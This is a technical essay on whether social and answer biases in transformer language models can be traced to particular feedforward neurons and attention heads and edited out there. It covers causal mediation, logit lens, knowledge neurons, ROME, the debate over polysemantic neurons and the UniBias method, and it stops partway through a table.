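# Is bias in transformer language models located in particular feedforward vectors and attention heads, and can it be edited out there?

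## What does it mean to say that a bias sits in part of a language model?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. They learn from human writing, and pick up biases along with grammar and facts. A model may tend to pick answer "A" in a multiple-choice test regardless of the question, or give "she" a higher probability than "he" when the text refers to a nurse. Since about 2020, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, have tried to trace such biases to particular parts of the network. Some report that switching off a few parts reduces the bias. To judge these reports, we need to know what the parts are and what it would take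 for a bias to be "in" one of them.

### From four words to two probabilities

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that", mostly on versions of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. In the paper's worked example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% as the next word and "he" 3.1%, so "he" is 0.14 times as likely as "she". When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he", so "he" is about 13 times as likely.

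The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). Each token has its own learned vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running state at the token's position. Every later step adds to this state, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

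A layer makes two additions. The first comes from its attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The prediction of the next word happens at the last token, "that", and the starting vector for "that" holds nothing about nurses. Some head has to bring the information over. It does so by comparing the state at "that" with the state at each token so far and turning the matches into weights that sum to one. If x₁ to x₄ are the states at the four tokens, a₁ to a₄ the weights, and W a fixed matrix that determines what this head copies, then

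head output = a₁x₁W + a₂x₂W + a₃x₃W + a₄x₄W

With a weight of 0.9 on "nurse", the output is mostly a transformed copy of the state at "nurse". Each head does this separately, and the attention output is the plain sum of the heads:

attention output = head₁ + head₂ + … + head_H

The second addition comes from the feedforward layer, which processes each token position on its own. It contains thousands of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Neuron i compares the current state x with a fixed pattern kᵢ and produces a single number, its activation mᵢ. That number scales a fixed vector vᵢ, the neuron's feedforward vector, and the layer adds up the results:

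feedforward output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Over twelve layers that comes to 36,864 feedforward vectors. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that many newer models use a gated design. In these models, mᵢ is the product of two numbers, but the sum has the same form.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final state at "that" by its output matrix. This gives every word in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the state is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the score of any single word is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in full; in words it is

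score of "she" = share of the token vector + shares of all the heads + shares of all the feedforward vectors

Subtracting the same equation for "he" from this one gives every head and every feedforward vector a number, which is positive if it pushed the model towards "she" and negative if it pushed towards "he". If a few terms make up most of the gap, it is natural to call them the biased components and to consider deleting them.

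The equation leaves out two things. First, transformers rescale the state before each step (layer normalisation), so the shares add up exactly only if we treat the scaling factor as fixed. Second, and more seriously, the terms depend on each other. A head in layer 3 may contribute nothing directly to "she" and still supply the information that makes a neuron in layer 9 fire, so deleting the head also changes the neuron's term. The sum therefore describes one run of the model well but is a poor guide to what the model will do once a term is removed.

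### Reading a vector as words

The logit lens is a way of reading any internal vector of the model as scores over the vocabulary, by multiplying the vector by the output matrix as if it were the final state.

In a toy model, the state has three numbers and the vocabulary has two words. The output matrix has the column (1, 2, 0) for "he" and (1, 0, 2) for "she", so a state of (1, 1, 1) scores 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 for "he" and 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 for "she". Through the lens, a feedforward vector v = (0, −0.5, 0.5) scores −1 for "he" and +1 for "she", so it promotes "she". If its neuron has an activation of 1 on the nurse prompt, the state becomes (1, 0.5, 1.5) and the scores become 2 and 4. Softmax then makes "he" e² / e⁴ ≈ 0.14 times as likely as "she", the same ratio as in the GPT-2 example. With an activation of 0.25, the scores would be 2.75 and 3.25, and the ratio would be closer to even, at 0.61.

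Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, separate a vector's scores from its activation. The scores, here −1 and +1, are the same on every prompt, but the activation changes with the prompt. Even if a vector strongly promotes "she" when read through the lens, it has no direct part in this bias if it is inactive when the prompt mentions a nurse.

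Geva and colleagues had graduate students look at the 30 top-scoring words of randomly sampled feedforward vectors and mark any shared theme. The students could tie 37% of the words to a theme in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Given random vectors of similar size, they still found themes for 16% and 22.7% of the words. People see patterns in noise, so a striking word list for one vector is weak evidence by itself. One of the WikiLM vectors has "Her", "She", "Their", "They" and "His" among its top words. Someone looking for gender bias might label it "female", but "pronouns" fits better, and deleting the vector could well disturb more than gender.

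The lens is also unreliable on some models, such as the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). One reason is that a model may represent the same thing differently in different layers, while the lens reads every layer as if it used the last layer's format.

### Answer bias and social bias

The nurse example is a social bias, which means treating or describing people differently according to their gender, race, nationality or other group. An answer bias is a preference for certain labels, options or positions regardless of the question's content. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) looked for the sources of several such preferences inside Meta's Llama-2 7B. The model chose "positive" more often than "negative" when sorting film reviews, and it favoured option A on multiple-choice questions.

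Answer biases and social biases require different searches. An answer bias should show up as a term in the sum that hardly changes between questions, such as an mᵢvᵢ that adds a little to "A" every time. The component behind a social bias must respond to the content of the prompt, because the push towards "she" has to appear for "nurse" and disappear or reverse for "man". It may be the same component that correctly favours "she" after "The actress said that".

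They also differ in what would count as a repair. A model that picks A too often gets questions wrong, and we can count the errors with the answer key. The nurse prompt has no answer key. Vig and colleagues treat the model as unbiased when it gives the two pronouns equal probability, a ratio of 1. The model gives "she" 88% of the probability it assigns to the two pronouns, which is far from equal but close to the 90% share of women among nurses in the US labour statistics used by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. For a sentence about one unknown nurse, equal probability seems to me the better standard for measuring harm, but that is a judgement about how people will use the model, and we can't make it by inspecting the model's neurons.

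### The tests

Four tests of social bias recur in the research on locating and removing it.

- Zhao and colleagues built WinoBias, 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people known by their occupations; the score is the gap in accuracy between links that fit the stereotype and links that go against it.
- Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, pair each context with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation, and count how often the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype (ideally 50% of the time).
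- Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, collected 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and count how often the model finds the more stereotyped sentence likelier (again, ideally 50%).
- Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote templates for 58,492 questions about two people from different groups, half with too little context for an answer and half with enough.

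*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gives an example of a BBQ item. A man and a woman were late, so the board meeting could not start on time, and the model is asked who the secretary was. The correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, so the correct answer becomes the man. This version detects models that would look fair only because they always choose "unknown".

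Since BBQ is a multiple-choice test, a model's preference for a particular answer position or word could be mistaken for a social bias. Parrish and colleagues guard against this by swapping the order in which the two people appear and by asking both a negative and a positive version of each question ("Who is bad at math?", "Who is good at math?"). A model shows the stereotype only if it names the girl for "bad" and the boy for "good". If it names the girl both times, it has a preference for the word "girl". Not every adaptation of a test includes such checks. To use WinoBias on chat models, *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) turned the WinoBias sentences into questions with options numbered 1 to 3, so a preference for option 1 could affect the result.

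The ideal score of 50% has an awkward property: a model that guesses at random reaches it. An edit that simply wrecks the model will therefore look like progress on StereoSet's stereotype score or on CrowS-Pairs. Nadeem and colleagues saw the problem and added a language score, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one. They combine the two as

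combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

Suppose a model has a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60. Its combined score is 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. If an edit brings the stereotype score to the ideal 50 but lowers the language score to 70, the combined score falls to 70, even though the edit would look like a complete success judged by the stereotype score alone.

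Nangia and colleagues designed CrowS-Pairs for masked models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, and they knew of no tractable way to compute its score for models that read from left to right. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, researchers now run it on left-to-right models too, using ordinary log-probabilities in place of the original measure. These scores are usable but do not measure quite the same thing. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system that passes WinoBias may still be biased, although failing the test does show bias.

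### Four meanings of "located here"

Suppose a study concludes that gender bias is located in one feedforward vector in layer 9. This could mean that the bias can be detected from the vector, that removing the vector reduces the bias, that the vector alone reproduces the bias, or that the vector is the best place to edit. One of these claims can be true when the others are false, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

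Reading the model's internals takes the least effort. The logit lens does this, as does probing, which means training a small classifier to predict some property, such as the gender of the person in the prompt, from the model's activations. Vig and colleagues object that a probe finds only a correlation, since the model may not use the information the probe detects. A high activation is little better as evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a later layer can cancel its effect. In the toy model, adding a second feedforward vector of (0, 0.5, −0.5) with the same activation would restore the tie, but the first vector would look just as biased through the logit lens as before.

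Researchers use ablation to test whether removing a component reduces the bias. They set the component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and run the model again. In the toy model, zeroing the activation restores the tie. Results from real models are harder to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero may be a value the component never takes in normal use, so the rest of the network receives a state unlike any that occurred in training, and the result reflects that disruption. The measured effect can then overstate the component's role. They also describe self-repair, in which later components change their output and make up for the missing one, so a component that contributes to the bias can show only a small effect when it is removed.

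Activation patching tests whether a component alone reproduces the bias by replacing the component's activation with the one it has on a different input. For example, we can run the model on "The nurse said that" and store the output of one head. We then run it on "The man said that", replace the head's output with the stored one, and let everything after the head proceed as usual. If the ratio of "he" to "she" falls from 13 to near 0.14, that head alone is enough to carry the bias. Vig and colleagues work in the opposite direction, keeping "nurse" in the prompt and giving the component the value it has with "man". They call the resulting change the indirect effect, the part of the word's influence that travels through the component. When they change the word and hold the component at its old value, they get the direct effect, the part that travels by other routes. Causal tracing, which is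 used to find where a model stores facts, is a related method.

Patching and ablation can give conflicting results without either being wrong. Suppose two heads both copy "nurse" to the last position, and later layers need only one copy. Ablating either head leaves the bias in place because the other head still supplies the copy, but patching in either one is enough to produce the bias.

Researchers can also study finer units than heads and neurons. They can patch an edge, the connection through which one component's output feeds into another. This tests a single route without changing the component's other effects. They can also train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's state as a combination of directions, using many more directions than the state has dimensions (typically 16 to 128 times as many, according to Zhang and colleagues). Researchers hope that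 each direction, called a feature, will respond to one recognisable thing, whereas a neuron may respond to several.

The remaining claim is that the component is the best place to edit, whether by steering or by changing weights. Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas a weight edit permanently changes chosen parameters. In the toy model, one could steer by subtracting (0, −0.5, 0.5) from the state on the nurse prompt, or edit the weights by overwriting v with zeros. Both give a tie, but the weight edit also applies to every other prompt, including "The actress said that", where the push towards "she" was right. Supporting the claim therefore requires showing that an edit to this component removes more of the bias, or does less damage, than an edit of similar size elsewhere.

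A good place to intervene on a behaviour need not be its source. Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half by increasing the weight of just ten feedforward vectors. Since increasing their weight made the text less toxic, those vectors are very unlikely to have been the source of the toxicity.

Each of these experiments needs a comparison with components picked at random. Early studies that Ferrando and colleagues review found that a transformer can lose a significant fraction of its attention heads without performing worse. So if a model still works after someone removes ten "biased" heads, we learn little about those ten. If the removal damages the model, the damage itself may pull a stereotype score towards 50. The control is to remove ten random heads, preferably from the same layers, and to repeat this with many random draws. If removing the chosen heads lowers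 the stereotype score from 60 to 54, but removing random sets typically lowers it to 55, there is almost no evidence that the chosen heads are special. If random sets instead leave the score at 60, and both kinds of removal affect general ability equally, there is real support for the claim that the bias sits in the chosen heads.

Some papers use a different control, which tests whether a component's effect is specific to its target. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer on Sudoku-style grids and identifies a head that suppresses digits already present in columns 4 to 6. Replacing the head's output with its average produced an effect of 1.426 logits on those columns and −0.170 on the control, which used other columns. This is good evidence that the head acts specifically on columns 4 to 6. But the control did not test other heads, so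 it doesn't show how many of them would have produced a similar effect.

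## Do feedforward layers store facts, and do single neurons have single jobs?

Researchers looking for biased components took most of their methods from earlier work on facts. In 2021 and 2022, several groups studied where a model stores a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and concluded that it is stored in the feedforward layers, possibly in a handful of neurons. A stereotype is also an association that the model learned from text, so the same methods might find it. Later studies have considerably weakened the conclusions about facts, and most of their objections also apply to bias.

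### Feedforward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) compares a feedforward layer to a lookup table. Each neuron's pattern kᵢ is a key, and its feedforward vector vᵢ is the value stored under that key. (Attention heads also have keys and values, but the shared names are a coincidence.) Unlike an ordinary table, which returns one entry per key, a feedforward layer returns a weighted sum of thousands of values.

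The team looked at the text that made individual neurons fire most strongly and found recognisable patterns, often shallow features of the wording. Their 2022 study found recognisable patterns in the values too, by looking at each vector's top-scoring words. Together the two papers connect kinds of input with kinds of output word, but those connections are not enough to store a fact. "Canada" should lead to "Ottawa" in a question about capitals and to "dollar" in one about currencies, so some part of the model has to combine the country with the relation.

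### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues took the bolder step in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They wrote each fact as a source, a relation and a target (Canada, capital, Ottawa) and argued that a few neurons, mostly in the top layers, hold it. To find these "knowledge neurons", they gave every neuron a score for its contribution to the correct answer:

score of neuron i = mᵢ × ∫₀¹ P′(γmᵢ) dγ

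Here mᵢ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, P(m) is the probability of "Ottawa" when we force the activation to m, and P′ is the slope of P. We raise the activation gradually from zero to its normal level, measure at each step how fast the probability of "Ottawa" is changing, and add up the changes. If we compute the integral exactly, it equals P(mᵢ) − P(0). If the probability is 0.60 at the normal activation and 0.45 at zero, the score is 0.15, which is how much the probability would fall if we ablated that neuron alone.

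Many neurons get a positive score on any one prompt, so the search keeps only those that score highly across different prompts for the same fact. When Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the method in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, they required a neuron to reach 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts. They then raised or lowered the 70% threshold in steps of five points until between two and five neurons were left.

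When Dai and colleagues set the activations of the chosen neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell and other words were largely unaffected. The effect on other words is the more informative result. The drop was close to guaranteed, because the score used to choose the neurons already measures what zeroing a neuron does to the answer. And if researchers adjust the threshold until two to five neurons remain, that small number is a setting and doesn't show how many neurons the fact depends on. Researchers later adapted this kind of score to look for "bias neurons", so the same two cautions apply to their counts.

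### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues (2022) worked with whole layers and token positions. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model on one prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The capital of Canada is" and gives "Ottawa" a probability P. The researchers save the internal states at every token and layer.
2. In the noised run, they add random noise to the vector for "Canada", so later layers receive little usable information about the country. The probability of "Ottawa" drops to P*.
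3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved state, for example the one at "Canada" after layer 15. The model recomputes everything that depends on it, and "Ottawa" gets the probability P′.

The effects are then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of the restored state = P′ − P*

If the value were 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the noised run and 0.45 in the restored run (made-up numbers), the noise would lower it by 0.70, and restoring the single state would recover 0.35, or half of the loss. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where a clean state helps recover the answer. The researchers can also compare feedforward layers with attention by restoring the output of only one or the other.

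Meng and colleagues found that feedforward layers in the middle of the model mattered early on, and that attention in the top layers mattered just before the answer. They concluded that the middle feedforward layers retrieve a fact and attention then copies it to the output.

Restoring the state after layer 15 restores everything that the first fifteen layers have added. A high value there on the maps therefore shows that the information passes through that point, but doesn't show that layer 15 supplied it. The noise is also too imprecise to isolate bias well. On the prompt "The nurse said that", it would remove the fact that the word names a person along with any association with women. Vig and colleagues replace "nurse" with "man", which keeps more of the prompt constant and so isolates gender better.

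### ROME, a rank-one edit

If a middle feedforward layer retrieves the fact, changing that layer should change the model's output for that fact. Meng and colleagues based Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this idea. ROME alters the output matrix of a single feedforward layer.

Suppose we want the model to answer that Canada's capital is Rome. We first record the activations m₁ to mₙ of the layer's neurons at "Canada". We then search for an output vector that would make the model say "Rome" if the layer produced it at that position. Let d be the difference between this wanted output and the present one. ROME adds some multiple of d to every feedforward vector in the layer:

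new vᵢ = vᵢ + uᵢd, where u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + … + uₙmₙ = 1

Because of the condition on the multiples, the additions sum to exactly d at "Canada", and the layer now produces the wanted output there. The edit is called "rank-one" because all the changes are multiples of one vector.

In a layer with just two neurons, whose activations at "Canada" are 2 and 1, we could choose multiples of 0.4 and 0.2, since 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. On another word, where the activations are 0 and 1, the edit shifts the output by 0.2d, an unwanted side effect. On a word with activations 1 and −2 it has no effect at all. Many choices of multiples satisfy the condition, and ROME picks the one that disturbs other inputs least on average:

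u = C⁻¹m / (mᵀC⁻¹m)

where m is the list of activations at "Canada" and C records how strongly the layer's neurons tend to fire together over a large sample of text.

ROME therefore changes every feedforward vector in its layer, by different amounts, and does not use knowledge neurons. Its success would at most be evidence about the layer as a whole, rather than individual neurons. Even this evidence is in doubt, because Hase and colleagues (2023) found discrepancies between causal tracing results and the effects of ROME edits.

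### Two neurons for "these" and "those"

By 2024 the main argument for stored facts was that the edits worked. Niu and colleagues tried the same methods on grammar instead of facts, testing the agreement between "those" and "horses" in sentences like "Carl cures those horses". They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that match a grammatical sentence with a version containing a small error ("Carl cures that horses"). For each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun, they built prompts from 1,000 different sentences and ran the search for knowledge neurons. The main results are for BERT, an older masked model.

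The search found a neuron for plurals in layer 9 and one for singulars in layer 10. The plural neuron appeared in 100% of the combinations with "these" or "those". The singular neuron appeared in 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". Neither neuron appeared for the opposite grammatical number. Grammar was about as localised as facts. To narrow the results to two to five neurons, Niu and colleagues had to set the share of prompts in which a neuron must appear between 62% and 78% for six sets of agreement sentences, and between 52% and 81% for six kinds of fact. The neurons for both were in the same top layers.

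Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron, so its effect is fairly general. But the edit rarely changed which determiner BERT rated as more likely. The correct determiner had the higher probability in 100% of cases before the edit and in 94.8% afterwards, the largest drop in the four sets of sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

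The plural neuron also affected "scattered". English grammar doesn't require a plural noun after "scattered" ("scattered rioting" is fine), but writers use it more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron follows how often words occur together, which overlaps with the grammatical rule but isn't identical to it.

ROME did much better on the basic test. It produced the intended answer for 96% to nearly 100% of edits in GPT-2 XL, depending on the kind of fact, and for all edits in Llama-2 7B. But the new "facts" had few of the consequences they should have had. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. An edit that made the model write "the authors … is" did not change "the pilots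 … are". The split that causal tracing found between middle feedforward layers and late attention did not hold generally either. It disappeared on grammatical examples, and many individual facts didn't show it.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feedforward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammar result alone doesn't establish this, because the same layers could hold both facts and grammar. It does show that the search returns a few neurons for very different things, so a short list of neurons is weak evidence that they hold what we were looking for. The toothache and Canada examples are more damaging, because the edits changed the answer to one wording and left the rest of the association intact.

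Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Knowledge Localization* that it is too rigid to assume a few neurons store each fact. They propose a more general account, "query localization", in which the neurons are associated with the query instead of the fact itself. If so, a search that uses one style of prompt may find neurons associated with that style.

The critique supports looking for bias in neurons but casts doubt on editing it there. A stereotype is more like the link between "scattered" and plural nouns than like a fact such as the capital of Canada, because the model learns it from words that often occur together, such as "nurse" and "she". Neurons that track such patterns are therefore a plausible place to find it. But an edit that behaves like the toothache edit would correct the association for "nurse" and not for "the person who looks after patients on the ward", and the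 model would still pass a test that uses only the word "nurse".

### Neurons with several jobs

Switching off a neuron makes most sense if the neuron does one thing. For several years the standard view was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the well-known example of a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

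The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept, with some interference between them. Two concepts can use perpendicular directions in a plane without affecting each other. A third fits if all three directions are 120 degrees apart, but activating one concept then lowers the reading for each of the others by 0.5. This interference is tolerable if the concepts seldom occur together. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many more directions with much less overlap.

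If models do this on a large scale, studying one neuron at a time is the wrong approach, and researchers first need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to recover the concepts. Studies from 2023 seemed to confirm this. Anthropic found that the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project could make sense of only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

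### The 2026 case for single jobs

Both of those figures appear in Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which disputes the standard view. Cammarata argued that networks looked tangled mostly because of poor tools and older designs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started the OpenAI project, had earlier helped establish the idea of superposition.

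In a gated feedforward layer, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the layer either adds the neuron's vector or subtracts it. Each sign is one "pole" of the neuron. Cammarata's central estimate, from the open model Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In an improved version of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

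On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things have triggers with a common origin. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy". As it developed, it also came to respond to "diy" and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the final neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how closely the rater examines weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people around him. Whether that is one job or several matters little for understanding the network, but it matters to someone who wants to delete an association with one group of people.

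Two other papers support the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported in January that feedforward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In a companion paper to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

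Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random passages seldom resemble the text that triggers a given neuron. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Most of the neurons had a single or dominant role. Some were polysemantic, such as one used mainly for Colorado and occasionally for tornadoes.

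### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier work labelled a neuron by the text that makes it fire. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. They read this output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which, unlike the logit lens, accounts for what later layers do with a vector. It does this using Jacobians, which measure how a small change in one layer's state affects later ones, averaged over a large number of token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average.

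Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on another about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In both cases it adds "John", though its inputs alone make it look like a textbook case of polysemanticity. The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This should help researchers interpret neurons in the middle layers, where the logit lens has often been unreliable.

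The 1% concerns only what a neuron adds on one occasion. A neuron could still pass if it added unrelated concepts on different prompts, for instance by firing positively on one and negatively on another. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore support each other, although they measure different things.

Shone and Dunlap's view of how models store facts falls between that of Dai and colleagues and that of their critics. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the fact isn't stored in just two to five of them. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, which suggests that researchers can still work out how the model arrives at it.

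### How many neurons a prediction needs

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9% or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share is about 18% instead of 7.8% if we include an always-on feedforward block that they had left untouched.

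These figures concern how many neurons contribute to a task, so they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job. Each neuron could have a single job even if a task requires many of them. To test the claim, inneratom-ai planned a separate labelling study.

The loss measure may also overlook neurons that matter for bias, because it averages over ordinary text, where few tokens are pronouns that could reveal a stereotype. Zeroing the weakest activations could considerably change the probabilities of "he" and "she" after "nurse" while barely changing the average loss.

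### Switching off a "biased" neuron

Suppose a search finds a neuron that pushes the model towards "she" after "nurse". If the standard view is right, the neuron probably also contributes to unrelated behaviour, and zeroing it will damage that behaviour in ways we couldn't predict from the neuron's label. The association is also likely to survive, because a combination of many neurons encodes it and we have removed only one. It would be better to find that combination and remove the corresponding direction from the activations.

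If Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap are right, editing a neuron still has side effects, but we can predict them much better. The neuron's one job may be to add "she", whether the prompt contains "nurse", "actress" or "my sister". The bias would then be in whatever makes "nurse" activate the neuron, not in the neuron itself. That could be a head that copies information from "nurse" or earlier neurons that respond to the word. Deleting the neuron would also affect "my sister", which cutting that connection would avoid. The John neuron raises the same difficulty, since deleting it to remove the model's knowledge of who wrote the fourth Gospel would also affect its output about a password tool.

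Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes both its positive and negative poles, so it may remove two jobs even if each pole has only one. Someone who finds a bias in the negative pole can instead block only the negative activations and keep the positive ones. This would be necessary for few of the "clean" neurons if, like the John neuron, they are active mainly on one side.

A gentler way to use a neuron we understand is to steer the model with it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap added neurons' output vectors to the activations of open models and steered their behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Such a vector is therefore useful for controlling a model's output, including a bias that many other neurons help to produce.

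## Do some components favour one answer whatever the question?

An answer bias, unlike a social bias, should come from components that favour the same answer whatever the question. UniBias, a method Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, searches for feedforward vectors and attention heads that do this and switches them off. If those components are a source of bias, the model should then get more answers right.

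The setting is in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved case. A prompt might hold one review labelled "positive", one labelled "negative", and a third with no label. Models handle such prompts well but are sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. When Zhou and colleagues changed the examples, their order or the prompt's format, the accuracy of Llama-2 7B varied by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on what they changed.

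### Three preferences in Llama-2 7B

Some label words seem to have an advantage before the model receives any input. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to every feedforward vector, kept those with a label word among their ten highest-scoring words, and added up the scores for each label. "Positive" had a higher total than "negative", and the model also favoured "positive" in its answers on SST-2, a standard collection of film reviews. With "good" and "bad" as the labels, the gap in scores and the imbalance in answers were both larger. With "satisfied" and "disappointed", "disappointed" had the higher total and the model favoured it.

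These totals come from the weights alone, which makes them suitable for measuring a preference that doesn't depend on the question. But they count every vector equally, whether or not its neuron fires on film reviews. Three pairs of words are also weak evidence, since they would agree in direction by chance one time in eight.

The evidence on attention heads is more direct. Models tend to repeat the label of the last example in the prompt, which is called recency bias. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B one positive and one negative example, followed by one of 40 test reviews. Head 29 in layer 16 put much more attention on the last example whatever the right answer was, even after the researchers swapped the two examples, and its output favoured that example's label. Head 19 in the same layer divided its attention about evenly on average, but on individual reviews it usually gave more weight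 to the example with the correct label. Its attention alone would be enough to classify 35 of the 40 reviews correctly.

The preference for option A had two sources. On ARC, a set of science questions with four options, the feedforward vectors favoured the letter "A", while one head favoured whichever option came first, even after the researchers rearranged the options. Since A normally comes first, both usually favour the same option. Labelling the options D, C, B, A from top to bottom would make them favour different ones. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) had already documented this "selection bias" in 20 models and identified a preference for particular letter tokens as one of its main causes. The head that favours the first option would be a separate cause, and correcting only for letters would not remove its effect.

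### How UniBias chooses what to switch off

UniBias applies three criteria. For a feedforward vector with scores g₁ to g_c for the c possible labels, and activations m₁ to m_p on p prompts, it computes

relatedness = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_c

bias = the average distance of the label scores from their mean

variation = standard deviation of the activations / mean of the activations

A vector counts as biased if its relatedness and bias are above their thresholds and its variation is below its threshold. High relatedness means that the vector is connected to the labels. Low variation means that it makes nearly the same contribution to every question, so it can't help tell the questions apart.

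A head's output changes from prompt to prompt, so UniBias takes the output at the last token before the answer and averages relatedness and bias over the prompts. For variation, it measures how much the head's label scores vary across them.

The bias formula printed in both the preprint and the NeurIPS proceedings adds up each score's deviation from the mean without removing the signs, and these deviations always sum to zero. For instance, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7 and deviations of +0.2 and −0.2. Zhou and colleagues therefore cannot be using the formula as printed. The accompanying text describes the size of the deviation, so they presumably use absolute values or squares. The following example, with invented numbers, uses absolute values.

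| | Vector P | Vector Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "positive" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
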